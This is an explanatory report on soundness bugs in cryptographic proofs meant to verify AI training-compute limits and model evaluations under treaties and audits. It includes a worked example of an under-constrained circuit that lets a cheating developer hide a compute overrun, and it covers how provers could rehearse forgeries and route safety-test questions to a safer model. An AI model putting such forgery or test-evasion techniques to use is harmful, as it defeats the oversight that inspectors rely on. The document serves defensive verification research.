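# Soundness bugs in cryptographic proofs for AI treaties and audits when the prover may cheat

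## What a cryptographic proof guarantees and how a bug breaks it

A cryptographic proof of computation is a short piece of data showing that a program ran correctly and gave a stated result. The recipient can check it in a fraction of the time the program took to run. Many such proofs are also zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing about the program's private inputs. The theory dates from the mid-1980s. Most practical use has been in blockchains, where applications built on a single proof system, SP1, secure more than $5.5 billion (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026, *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*).

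Several groups of researchers want to use the same tools to check claims about AI systems. An auditor usually needs access to a model to certify it, but Garg, Goel and colleagues point out in *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?* that companies may not want to reveal a model even to auditors. Limits on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, face the same difficulty. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10^25 operations for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and regulators depend on developers to report how many operations they used. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* to replace these reports with proofs that the developer would produce during training.

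A cryptographic proof is only as reliable as its soundness, the property that a false claim has at most a negligible chance of passing verification. A single mistake in the design or code can destroy soundness while everything still appears to work.

### Claim, witness and commitment

Suppose a treaty sets a compute limit, and a developer has to show an inspectorate that its latest training run stayed under it. The developer will not hand over the model, the data or the training recipe. In cryptographic terms, the developer is the prover, which makes the claim and produces the proof, and the inspectorate is the verifier, which checks it. The public claim is that the run behind this model used no more than a stated number of operations. The private data that make the claim true are called the witness, and here they consist of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the training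 data and all the intermediate values of the computation.

Garg and colleagues describe the general case as a proof that the prover knows some w for which f(w) = x. Both sides know the function f and the result x, but only the prover knows w. The function can be as large as a whole training run. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a proof system for claims about the training of language models, the public information is the declared architecture, the training objective, the evaluation texts, a fingerprint of the weights and a claimed number. The witness w consists of the weights and the activations, which are the values the model computes internally as it processes a text.

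A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes data in advance. Without it, the developer could run the proof on a smaller model that stayed under the limit. Kolli and Anand (2026) describe its two properties in *Verification in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes. It is hiding, so nobody can learn the data from the fingerprint, and binding, so the prover cannot later open it to reveal different data. In the scheme of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer commits to the training specification, the dataset, the starting weights and the compute limit before training begins. Every later proof has to match those fingerprints.

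A proof system of this kind provides guarantees to both the prover and the verifier. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim can always convince the verifier. Soundness means that no prover can get a false claim accepted, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge protects the prover. Kolli and Anand define it through a simulator, an efficient algorithm that has no contact with the prover and still produces a transcript that nobody can tell from a real one. Since the verifier could have produced such a transcript alone, it learns nothing from the real one except that the claim is true.

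Soundness is the hardest of these to establish in practice because the definition covers every strategy a cheating prover might use, including those the verifier's side has not thought of.

### From a training run to a list of equations

A proof system works on equations, so somebody has to translate the computation first. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attach a running counter to the training record. The total after step t is the total after the previous step plus the cost of the current one:

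F(t) = F(t−1) + F_step(t), with F(t) ≤ limit at every step.

The first part is already an equation, but the second is an inequality, which takes more work. Proof systems calculate in a finite field, which in the simplest case means whole numbers that wrap around at some large prime p. The only basic operations are addition and multiplication, so programmers have to build "less than", "if" and rounding out of sums and products.

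Cryptographic proof systems often rely on extra values that the prover supplies. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security flaws in these systems, gives an example. To show that a secret number X is not zero, the prover supplies a second number H, and the verifier's side requires that X · H = 1. Zero times anything is zero, so a suitable H exists only if X is not zero. Cryptographers call an equation like this a constraint, and the whole list of constraints a circuit.

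The programmer therefore writes both the code that fills in the values, including H, and the list of constraints those values must satisfy. Only the constraints protect the verifier, because a cheating prover can discard the code and write in any values it likes. Chaliasos and colleagues describe a common mistake in which a programmer computes a value correctly but forgets to constrain it. The code looks right and gives the right answer when the prover is honest.

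Writing a new circuit for every claim is slow and error-prone. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, avoids this because its designers write the constraints once, for a general-purpose processor. The user then writes an ordinary program, called the guest program. The zkVM runs it instruction by instruction and records every intermediate state in a table, and the constraints check that each row follows from the rows before it. For an addition, for example, the result register must equal the sum of the two input registers, wrapped around at 2^32 as on a 32-bit chip. The verifier receives a short proof that the prover knows a table satisfying all the constraints, without seeing the table or the private inputs.

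An AI training run is far too large to be the guest program, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a checker instead. The developer's own chips repeat the calculation the inspectorate has asked about and pass the results to the checker, which compares them with the commitments and verifies selected operations. They estimate that this takes about 100,000 times less computation than re-running the calculation inside the zkVM. They say the inspectorate need only trust one public program, the specifications of some special-purpose circuits for floating-point arithmetic, and the soundness of the zkVM.

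This still requires a lot of trust. A production zkVM contains hundreds of thousands of equations, according to Wen and colleagues. A compiler also translates the program that the inspectorate reads into the one that the zkVM runs. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines compiler errors, which can lead the zkVM to issue a valid proof about a program that nobody meant to write.

### Random questions and the hash that replaces them

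The verifier makes a random check, because checking every equation on every row would mean doing as much work as the prover and seeing the whole witness. In outline, the prover combines all the constraints into a single polynomial that is zero everywhere if every constraint holds, and commits to that polynomial. The verifier then picks a random point and asks for the polynomial's value there.

This works because a polynomial of degree d that is not zero everywhere has at most d roots. If even one constraint fails, the polynomial is not zero everywhere, so a random point misses the failure with probability at most d divided by the size of the field. With a degree of about a million (2^20) and a field of 2^120 elements, a false claim passes with probability at most 2^20 / 2^120 = 2^-100.

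The prover must commit to its polynomial before the verifier draws the point, because a prover who knew the point in advance could choose a false polynomial that is zero there. In a live exchange, the verifier ensures this order by waiting for the commitment.

A live exchange is awkward for a treaty, though, since many states may want to check the same proof, some of them years later. The usual remedy is the Fiat-Shamir transform, in which the prover feeds everything it has sent so far into a cryptographic hash function and uses the output as the verifier's question. Nobody can predict the output before fixing the input, so the question is effectively random, and anyone can recompute it later. The result is a non-interactive proof, a single file that the developer can publish.

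*Unfaithful Claims* (2026), a report by the security firm OtterSec, states the rule that makes this safe: any value that affects a check must go into the hash before the hash produces the question. If the programmer leaves one out, the prover can compute the question first and then solve for the missing value that makes the check pass. OtterSec found this mistake in six systems.

The hash also gives a cheating prover more attempts. Against a live verifier, the prover gets one try, and the verifier sees any failure. Working alone, it can change an irrelevant detail, hash again and receive a new question, as often as its computers allow. With 2^80 tries that each succeed with probability 2^-100, its overall chance of success is about 2^-20, or one in a million. Engineers therefore want the chance of success per try to be very small. Each extra bit of security roughly doubles the work of an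 attacker who relies on luck. The Ethereum Foundation (2025), which supports the Ethereum blockchain, set the developers of its zkVMs a target of 100 bits of provable security by the end of May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of that year.

### Soundness error and soundness bug

The 2^-100 in the example above is a soundness error, the small probability that a cheating prover passes by luck in a correctly built system. Designers calculate it from quantities such as the size of the field, the degree of the polynomial and the number of questions, and they can lower it by adding rounds of questions. Kolli and Anand show that if a cheating prover passes one round half the time, it passes k independent rounds with probability (1/2)^k.

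The number need not be tiny for an inspectorate to plan around it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the inspectorate check a random sample of training steps, because proving all of them would take too much computation. If 1% of the steps are false and the inspectorate samples 1,000, the chance that it misses every false one is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. That is far larger than 2^-100, and they describe their scheme as "detection-grade". Sampling 2,000 steps would reduce the chance to about two in a billion.

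These calculations rest on assumptions, including that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any attacker to solve. That assumption can fail. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports the foundation's warning of 6 December 2026 that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system used by privacy applications such as Tornado Cash. White, in *Assume it's cooked*, identifies the system as BN254, an elliptic curve on which many zero-knowledge proofs depend, and puts the money then in Tornado Cash at about $491 million. The foundation has not explained the weakness or what an attack would cost. Users of proofs that depend on BN254 can no longer rely on the soundness error that the designers calculated.

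The calculation also depends on the constraints expressing the claim and the verifier code checking them as the design requires. A soundness bug is a mistake in the constraints or in that code. A prover who knows of the bug can get false claims accepted at will. Adding rounds does not help, because the prover can pass each one, and neither does raising the security level from 100 bits to 128.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add up the probabilities of the different ways a prover could cheat their scheme, and one term in the sum is the soundness error of the zkVM. In a correct zkVM that term is close to zero. If the prover knows of a suitable bug, it is effectively 1, and the other terms no longer matter. An inspectorate that quotes 2^-100 as its risk of being deceived has left out the probability that such a bug exists and that the developer knows of it. Nobody can calculate that probability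 from the design, and it is almost certainly many orders of magnitude larger than 2^-100.

### A block counter with one constraint missing

A toy version of the compute limit shows how little it takes. Suppose the treaty counts compute in blocks of 100 units and allows 5 blocks per training run. The true total, N, is a trade secret. Other constraints, assumed correct, tie N to the committed training record. The developer publishes only the number of full blocks, q, and keeps the remainder, r, private. The circuit has three conditions:

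- N = 100q + r
- r < 100 (and not negative)
- q ≤ 5

Together they keep N to at most 599 whatever values a prover fills in, because q is at most 5 and r is at most 99. A run of 1,000 units therefore cannot pass.

The middle condition takes the most constraints because the field has no "less than" operation. One way to enforce it is to write r as seven binary digits. Each digit b needs the constraint b · (b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy, and one more constraint makes the digits add up to r. This shows that r is below 128. Doing the same for 99 − r excludes the values from 100 to 127. The comparison would take one line in an ordinary program, but here it needs 16 constraints and 14 extra private values. According to Chaliasos and colleagues, programmers sometimes leave out input checks by oversight, and sometimes for efficiency because they believe another part of the system will make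 them.

Suppose the programmer has left out this condition, and a developer has used 1,000 units, which is twice the limit. The true values are q = 10 and r = 0, which fail the limit check, so the developer enters q = 3 and r = 700 instead. The first condition holds because 300 + 700 = 1,000, and the last holds because 3 is below 5. The published report shows three blocks and comes with a valid proof. The developer can hide an overrun of any size this way, by choosing q = 0 and putting the entire total into r.

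The proof shows, with a soundness error of 2^-100, that the developer knows values with N = 100q + r and q ≤ 5, and the developer does know such values. The cryptography has not failed, but the statement it proves is weaker than the one the inspectorate thinks it is checking.

Circuits like this are under-constrained, meaning they have too few equations to determine a value. *AC4* (2024), a paper on detecting such errors, defines the fault as accepting several different outputs for a single input. In the toy circuit, a total of 1,000 should give only one block count. With the remainder unchecked, every q from 0 to 10 satisfies the first condition, and six of those eleven values also pass the limit. Wen and colleagues use a similar real bug in the zkVM OpenVM as their worked example, in which a missing range check let a prover substitute one number for another in an instruction.

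The opposite mistake is much easier to notice. If the programmer had typed r < 99, the circuit would be over-constrained, and an honest developer with a run of 199 units could not prove a true claim. That developer would complain the same day. Nobody has a reason to complain about the missing constraint, as these four cases show:

| True total N | Values filled in | All constraints present | r < 100 missing |
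|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | q = 2, r = 50 (honest) | accepted | accepted |
| 599 | q = 5, r = 99 (honest) | accepted | accepted |
| 1,000 | q = 10, r = 0 (honest) | rejected | rejected |
| 1,000 | q = 3, r = 700 (false) | rejected | accepted |

The two circuits differ only in the last row. Honest software computes q and r by ordinary division, so r is always below 100 and the missing constraint makes no difference. The obvious safety test, a run of 1,000 units that should fail, does fail because the software fills in q = 10. Testers could try every possible total this way and never see a wrong result. To expose the bug, someone has to write a false witness that no honest program would produce and check whether the constraints accept it.

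Altering witness values at random is a poor way to find under-constrained bugs, since a real witness holds millions of values. Wen and colleagues tried it on 37 known bugs in six zkVMs. A stripped-down version of their testing tool, which compared outputs and blindly altered the witness, found none of the 28 under-constrained bugs and all nine of the others.

Zero knowledge makes this cheating harder to detect. In an ordinary audit, inspectors could see the remainder r and notice that 700 is above the maximum of 99, but a zero-knowledge proof hides r from them. An honest developer that used 350 units (q = 3, r = 50) and the cheating one that used 1,000 (q = 3, r = 700) both publish a count of three blocks, a commitment and a proof that the verifier code accepts. The hiding property prevents the inspectorate from telling the commitments apart, and zero knowledge prevents it from telling the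 proofs apart. If it could tell the proofs apart, they would be leaking information about r, which honest developers were promised would stay secret. Wen and colleagues call forgeries of this kind "invisible by construction". *Zcash Bug Could Have Let Attackers Print Cryptocurrency Out of Thin Air* (Torpey, 2026) describes the same difficulty in the private cryptocurrency Zcash, where a soundness bug came to light in June 2026 and outsiders could not easily confirm that nobody had used it.

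## How a claim about a training run or a model would be proved

Regulators already ask developers for claims of this kind, but they take the answers on trust. A US executive order of 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which, like the EU's threshold, relied on developers' own counts. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that no technical means of checking a training run exists yet, so neither government could have demanded a proof. An Illinois law of July 2026 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit need not involve cryptography, though, and an auditor who can see the model and the training records has little use for it.

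The case for proofs is stronger between states, which are unlikely to open their developers' models to a rival's inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), gives two examples of rules that a treaty might contain. One is that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train, which needs a proof about the training run. The other is that a model scores below some level on a test of a dangerous ability, which needs a proof about the finished model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the tools must exist before negotiations start. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without a verification system.

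### Fixing the run in advance

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is for the first kind of rule. Their running example is Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights. Meta trained it on 16,384 chips with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU threshold. Before a run like this starts, the developer would publish a single hash:

h = H( H(specification) ‖ R(starting weights) ‖ R(dataset) ‖ H(claims) )

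Here H is a hash function and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. R is the root of a Merkle tree, which lets the developer commit to a long list and later reveal one item without the rest. The developer hashes every item, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. To show that an item was in the list, the developer supplies the item and the neighbouring hash at each level, which is about 30 hashes for a billion items.

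The specification is a private, machine-readable description of one training step. It includes the layers and their sizes, the numerical precision, the order in which servers combine their results, and the random seed. The claims include the compute limit, which is public. The specification fixes the number of operations per step, so multiplying that number by the number of steps gives the total for the run.

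On its own, this hash is what the paper calls "a signed declaration of intent", because the developer could publish it and then train something else. The protocol therefore begins with a genesis proof. Once the hash is public, the inspectorate picks random positions in the committed dataset, so the developer cannot prepare the answer in advance. The developer runs one full training step on the examples at those positions, beginning from the committed starting weights, and proves that the examples came from those positions and that the step followed the specification. The updated weights become the first link in a chain of records that runs to the end of training.

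### Recording the run as it happens

At every later step, the developer's chips compute Merkle roots for six arrays of numbers in each layer and publish them. Each step's entry also includes a hash of the previous entry, so nobody can change an old entry without changing every later one. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, the chips would hash about 35 gigabytes per step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would slow training by 0.5 to 1.5%.

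The record is useful only if the developer can later reproduce the same numbers to the last bit, which ordinary training does not allow. Chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result, and that order varies with the timing of thousands of parallel threads. Forcing a fixed order slows the computation. With a 7-billion-weight model on eight chips, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) and 8.2% for texts of 8,192 tokens.

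Even with a fixed order, chips occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error. At published error rates, a run the size of Llama's would contain roughly 100 to 1,000 such flips. An inspectorate could not tell from a single flip whether it was an accident or tampering, and a careful cheat might try to disguise changes as accidents. The paper lists this as an open problem.

So far every record comes from the developer, which could invent a consistent set for a run that never took place while its chips did something else. The design therefore adds network taps, devices that the inspectorate attaches to the cables between servers. A large model does not fit on one server, so the servers must exchange intermediate results at every step. The tap hashes this traffic, and the developer must later show that the numbers in its record match the ones that passed through the cable. Hashing also avoids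 the need to store the traffic itself, which Baker and colleagues put at around 100 gigabytes per second on such a connection, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds.

The taps are one of the least finished parts of the design. They cannot capture traffic inside a server. The software that moves data between NVIDIA's chips has no stable public format, so engineers would first have to work out which bytes on the cable correspond to which numbers in the model. Nobody has yet built an open, formally verified tap that hashes at 400 gigabits per second or more. Until one exists, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would let early adopters use programmable network cards that sign their own hashes. These cards offer weaker protection against an opponent who can tamper with firmware or the supply chain.

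The inspectorate must not have the tap's secret key, because it could then guess likely traffic and test its guesses against the hashes. In the security analysis, the tap and the developer hold the key. The analysis does not cover a tap that colludes with the developer, which is a large omission if the developer is a state with an intelligence service.

### Random challenges

The inspectorate now has a long list of hashes and has to decide which to test. As with the random point in a single proof, the choice has to stay secret until the record is fixed. Before training, the inspectorate commits to a random seed. After the last step, it signs the end of the chain to fix the record, and then reveals the seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries the developer has to prove. If the developer cannot produce one of them, the inspectorate must reject the run, because drawing a replacement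 would let the developer hide something by claiming to have lost it.

Keeping the weights for the latest 100 steps of a Llama-sized run takes 81 terabytes of storage. To answer challenges about the whole run, the developer needs to keep either every step's data or checkpoints from which it can replay any step exactly.

Suppose a challenge falls on one entry in the output of a matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of the work. That entry comes from one row of inputs and one column of weights, multiplied pair by pair and added up. The developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the step on its own chips, and passes the row, the column and the output to the zkVM as private values. Inside the zkVM, the public checking program verifies that:

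1. the row belongs to the root published for that layer's input;
2. the column belongs to the root published for the weights at that step;
3. multiplying and adding them in the declared order, with the chip's own rounding, gives exactly the claimed output;
4. the output belongs to the root published for that array;
5. if the result went on to another server, the same number appears at the right place in the message that the tap hashed.

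The inspectorate receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes and sees none of the numbers.

Checking every entry this way is impractical. One such matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B has 2,048 × 16,384 outputs, about 33.5 million. Each output needs 16,384 multiplications at roughly 90 constraints each, for a total of about 5 × 10^13 constraints. At the speed the paper assumes, 1,024 chips would need about 14 hours to prove that one matrix multiplication. Freivalds' algorithm is a quick test for matrix products that multiplies both sides by a random vector and compares the results, but it assumes exact arithmetic and would reject honestly computed results because of rounding.

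The inspectorate therefore samples entries, as it samples training steps. If a fraction f of them is false, k random picks miss every false one with probability

P(miss) = (1 − f)^k.

To push this below 10^-20 it needs k ≥ ln(10^20) / −ln(1 − f). For f = 1% that is 46.05 / 0.01005, or 4,583 entries. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use the approximation −ln(1 − f) ≈ f, which gives 46.05 / 0.01 = 4,605, slightly more than necessary. The result depends heavily on how much of the array is false:

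| Share of entries that are false | Chance that 4,605 samples miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 8 × 10^-21 |
| 0.1% | about 1% |
| 0.01% | about 63% |
| a single entry in 33.5 million | about 99.99% |

The 1% is a design choice, and more samples would lower it. The paper also leaves open how small a change could still benefit a cheating developer.

The figure of 10^-20 also applies only to an array that the inspectorate has already decided to examine, and the inspectorate must first sample a bad step. The chance of missing every bad step in 1,000 samples, calculated earlier as 1 in 23,000, is the largest source of error in the paper's security analysis (Appendix G). If only one step in a run of 100,000 is bad, 1,000 samples find it 1% of the time. The zkVM's soundness error is added 1,001 times, once for the genesis proof and once for each sampled step, but the total is still negligible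 if the zkVM is sound.

A compute limit is easier to police than these figures suggest, because a developer gains little by exceeding it slightly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues examine the main ways of hiding a large overrun. A model wider than declared has a weight tree of the wrong shape, so opening one weight exposes it. A developer that trains on α times the declared data must feed in uncommitted examples, and Q random checks all miss them with probability α^−Q. For twice the data, seven checks give a 99% chance of detection. If the developer runs extra training steps, the tap counts more exchanges than the record contains. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all the checks together would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

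The count at the tap needs no proof. The inspectorate compares two whole numbers, so a soundness bug in the zkVM would not affect the count. But the count does not limit compute by itself, because the number of operations per step comes from the private specification, and the inspectorate knows that only through the zkVM.

### The objection about cost

Researchers on AI treaties have generally considered zero-knowledge proofs too expensive for training. Shavit argued in 2023 that they could not handle long training runs on models with billions of weights. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), he proposed a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust instead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that Baker and colleagues estimated the overhead of proving a training run at about 500,000 times the cost of training. For a $100 million run, that would be $50 trillion.

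Another objection, noted in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), is that proofs of training generally do not hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the public verification program effectively contains it.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that both objections hold for earlier systems, which converted the whole model into exact field arithmetic and proved every operation. To protect secrecy, they use one general checking program and give it the specification as a private input, though the inspectorate could still infer the number of layers and the rough size of the model. To reduce the computation, they rely on the sampling described above. By their formula, checking 4,605 of 33.5 million entries cuts the work by a factor of about 7,300. Using special circuits for floating-point arithmetic instead of software emulation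 cuts it by another factor of about 11, for a total of roughly 80,000. Most of the reduction comes from checking fewer entries, which gives the inspectorate a statistical guarantee instead of a cryptographic one.

The estimated total overhead is 2 to 10% of the training budget, mostly from forcing a fixed order of operations. The proofs themselves cost only $326,000 for a $100 million run, but that covers just 10 proofs of complete training steps and about 10,600 narrower ones, many of which check a single operation. Proving a complete step costs about $14,000 and takes seven hours on 1,024 chips. Complete proofs for all 1,000 steps in the calculation above would cost the inspectorate about $14 million, or 14% of the training budget. The $326,000 price and the 1-in-23,000 figure therefore do not apply to the same inspection plan.

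None of this has been built yet. The paper estimates that a deployable proof of concept will take about 36 months, until mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips. It acknowledges that its assumed proving speed may be optimistic and that its figure of 90 constraints per multiplication could be anywhere from 50 to 150. The timetable also depends on solving 13 open problems. The riskiest concerns backpropagation, the part of each training step that computes how to change the weights. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in the training chips' native arithmetic. The first target is a model with a million weights, and if that turned out to be impossible, the protocol would need a redesign.

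The first version would also cover only the initial training of models that use all their weights on every input. It would exclude mixture-of-experts models, which activate a few parts of the network at a time, as well as reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres. A treaty that relied on it would need other evidence for these.

### What the inspectorate has to trust

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues ask the inspectorate to trust three things, of which the public checking program is probably the easiest to examine. The same program works for every model, from a small prototype to one with a trillion weights, so experts from all sides could study it for as long as they liked.

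The eight built-in circuits, for operations such as division, exponentials, square roots and hashing, are harder. One of them, for multiplying and adding, accounts for over 99% of the constraints. It splits every floating-point number into a sign, an exponent and a mantissa (the significant digits) and has to enforce the rounding rules on those parts. Rounding is a kind of division with a remainder, so the circuit needs range checks like the one missing from the block counter in the earlier example. If a programmer left one out, a developer might be able to get false products accepted at any step of the run. Chips also differ in how they order additions and round the results, so for now engineers have to write a separate version of the circuit for each model of chip, and someone has to confirm that the specification matches the chip.

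The design uses RISC Zero as its reference zkVM, whose developers have already had to fix a soundness bug. Another zkVM would work, but every proof, from genesis to the last step, would depend on the one the parties chose.

Developers write training code in tools such as PyTorch, and a converter has to turn that code into the specification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a faulty converter would only cause honest developers' proofs to fail, because the inspectorate checks the run against the committed specification, not the original code. Like the over-constrained circuit described earlier, a faulty converter would lead to complaints from honest developers but would not let a cheating developer forge a proof.

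The inspectorate also has to trust the taps, because they are its only independent evidence that the recorded computation is the one the chips performed.

### Proving how a model behaves

A rule about dangerous abilities requires a different proof. The developer commits to the finished weights, runs a test, and proves that those weights produced the reported answers. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general framework for this, which takes models in a standard file format and produces a certificate of their test results. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the demonstrations included image classifiers and small transformers (the type of network behind language models), with up to about 250,000 weights.

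ZkAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, also covers the training data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes two stages. The developer first commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that the weights came from training on that dataset. Auditors can later choose a function and ask for a proof of its result on the committed material. For instance, they could learn whether a certain document was in the training data without seeing the rest.

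These proofs are of little use if the developer knows the test in advance, because it can train the model to pass. *zkLLMPoT* addresses this by having the auditor choose the test texts only after the developer has committed to the weights. The auditor fixes the measure before that commitment. The measure could be the model's score on a set of requests it ought to refuse, or the gap between its scores for two groups of people. For a model of 13 billion weights, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove, and verification took under half a second. The proof does not cover training, so it takes far less computation than a proof of training would, and the amount does not grow with the number of training steps. It also cannot show how the developer trained the model or how much compute the training used.

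If the model passes the safety test, the inspectorate still has to know that people are using that same model, and only the commitment links the two. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs of inference, which show that a committed model produced a particular output from a particular input. If the answers users receive come with proofs against the same commitment as the safety test, the tested model must have produced them. Proving every answer is too slow at present. The fastest system in the comparison by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues needs up to 15 minutes for a single pass through a model of 13 billion weights, and an ordinary answer takes many passes. Newer systems can prove a whole generated text at once.

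An inspectorate could instead demand proofs for a random sample of answers after the developer has sent them. It would need a complete record of all the answers to sample from. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that simple checks on inference could be ready quickly, while robust checks on all inference would take longer and might need new hardware.

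The model a company serves can also differ subtly from the one in the proof. zkLLMPoT works on a copy of the weights rounded to integers, and the company may well serve the model in another format, so somebody has to show that the two versions behave alike. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer's code could switch to a safer model whenever a question looks like a safety test. A proof with a public architecture rules out such a switch inside the model, but the developer could still put one in the software that passes users' questions to it. Only proofs of the answers themselves would reveal that switch.

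### Hardware nobody declared

A sound proof establishes something about the run that the developer declared, but it cannot show that there was no other run. Baker and colleagues divide the inspectorate's work into three tasks. It has to verify that declared uses of AI chips are accurate and comply with the rules, that known clusters are doing nothing else, and that no clusters are hidden. Proofs address the declared uses, and taps help to find extra work on known clusters, but no proof can reveal a data centre that the inspectorate doesn't know about.

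A state could therefore train one model openly, with honest proofs at every step, and secretly train a larger one. It could also copy the compliant model to a hidden cluster and continue training there. The original proofs would remain valid, but the final model would have used more compute than any record showed.

The remedies are mostly physical and human: tracking of chips from factory to destruction, satellite images, whistleblowers, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues focus on activities that use thousands of chips for months, which are difficult to conceal completely. They reason that a cheating state will choose the part of the system least likely to catch it, so the whole is about as strong as its weakest part. A soundness bug is therefore of little use to a state that can hide 10,000 chips, because it has no need to forge a proof. But if inspectors can account for nearly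 all of a state's chips, an undiscovered bug in the zkVM may be the easiest way left to cheat.

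## What changes when the prover is a state or an AI developer

Nearly all practical experience with soundness bugs comes from blockchains. The usual attacker there is a thief who wants to create or withdraw coins with a false proof and sell them before anyone reacts. A state or AI developer bound by a treaty would put the same kind of bug to a different use, and its position would be stronger in several respects:

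| | Blockchain attacker | State or AI developer under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | money from a single theft | a lasting lead in AI |
| Budget | usually that of a small team | that of a leading AI company or a government |
| Patience | low, because a rival thief or a repair may come first | high, because the prover needs the exploit only when it has something to hide |
| Rehearsal | on a copy of public software | on a copy of the software, with its own chips, data and training records |
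| Control of the witness | often partial, because other computers hold the same transactions | complete |
| Does the loss surface? | usually, because money goes missing | perhaps never |

Some blockchain networks, such as Starknet, accept proofs only from provers they have approved, so an outsider who finds a soundness bug cannot exploit it. This defence does not work under a treaty, because the approved prover is the party that might cheat. The inspectorate cannot have someone it trusts more generate the proofs, since that person would need the weights and training records that the proofs are meant to keep secret.

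A false compute report would also be harder to notice than a theft. When a thief empties an account, the owner notices the loss, although hidden balances can delay this, as in Zcash. A false report takes nothing from the inspectorate. It lets a rival have a stronger model than it should, but better engineering could explain the model's strength equally well.

### Rehearsal on a private copy

A treaty prover could rehearse entire inspections in private, much as a thief can test an attack on a copy of a blockchain. It could draw its own random challenges and send the inspectorate nothing until its forgeries passed every time. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, accepts that a prover could secretly test attacks on replicas of the inspection equipment. The paper, a draft design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for a treaty between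 rival powers, assumes the worst case, in which the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies.

In Cankaya's main plan, computers belonging to the different parties would re-execute random samples of the recorded work in a sealed environment at the prover's data centre. The plan does not use zero-knowledge proofs, but they could replace re-execution once they mature. Cankaya argues that rehearsing an attack would not be enough, because the attacker would still have to get through every layer of defence on every attempt.

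That argument is stronger for the sealed computers than for proofs. A prover cannot be sure that its replica matches a machine the other side built. But the verifier code for a proof is public and gives the same answer every time, so the prover can test a forgery before sending it and withhold any that would fail.

### The covert adversary

Cryptographers traditionally design protocols to withstand either a semi-honest party, which follows the rules but studies every message for secrets, or a malicious party, which may do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) added an intermediate type, the covert adversary, which will break any rule but does not want to be caught. They thought this described many business, political and diplomatic settings, where exposure would damage a party's reputation.

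Their definition gives each protocol a deterrence factor, ε. If a party's strategy would succeed in cheating with probability x, the honest parties must detect it with probability at least ε · x. Cheating can still succeed, but it carries a known risk, which the designer can choose to suit the setting. In their protocol for computing a joint result from private data, one party prepares several scrambled copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one to check them. With three copies and each private bit split into three shares, ε is 1/2, and with ten of each it is about 0.9.

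Aumann and Lindell also require the protocol itself to detect the cheating. In their example, a party should send a random bit but always sends 1. A single exchange can't reveal this, because an honest party also sends 1 half the time. Forged zero-knowledge proofs can be even harder to detect, because they may look like honest ones no matter how many the inspectorate collects.

Cankaya applies the model to treaties. Unlike an openly hostile party, which can attack as often as it likes, a covert one has to stay hidden every time. The inspectorate can therefore add random checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk, without having to make every violation impossible.

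### When cheating pays

Let G be the gain from undetected cheating, C the penalty if the inspectorate detects it, and p the probability of detection. If compliance is worth zero, cheating has an expected value of

(1 − p) · G − p · C,

which is positive when p < G / (G + C). Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for arms control. For G = 1 and C = 9 it is 10%. A party that expects a lower risk of detection will cheat, and one that expects a higher risk will comply.

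A treaty could try to make up for weak detection with heavier penalties. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a paper on false reporting in supply chains, says the penalty must exceed G · (1 − p)/p, where G is the gain from cheating and p is the chance of detection. That threshold is nine times the gain when the chance of detection is 10%, 99 times at 1%, and 999 times at 0.1%, and no penalty is large enough if detection is impossible.

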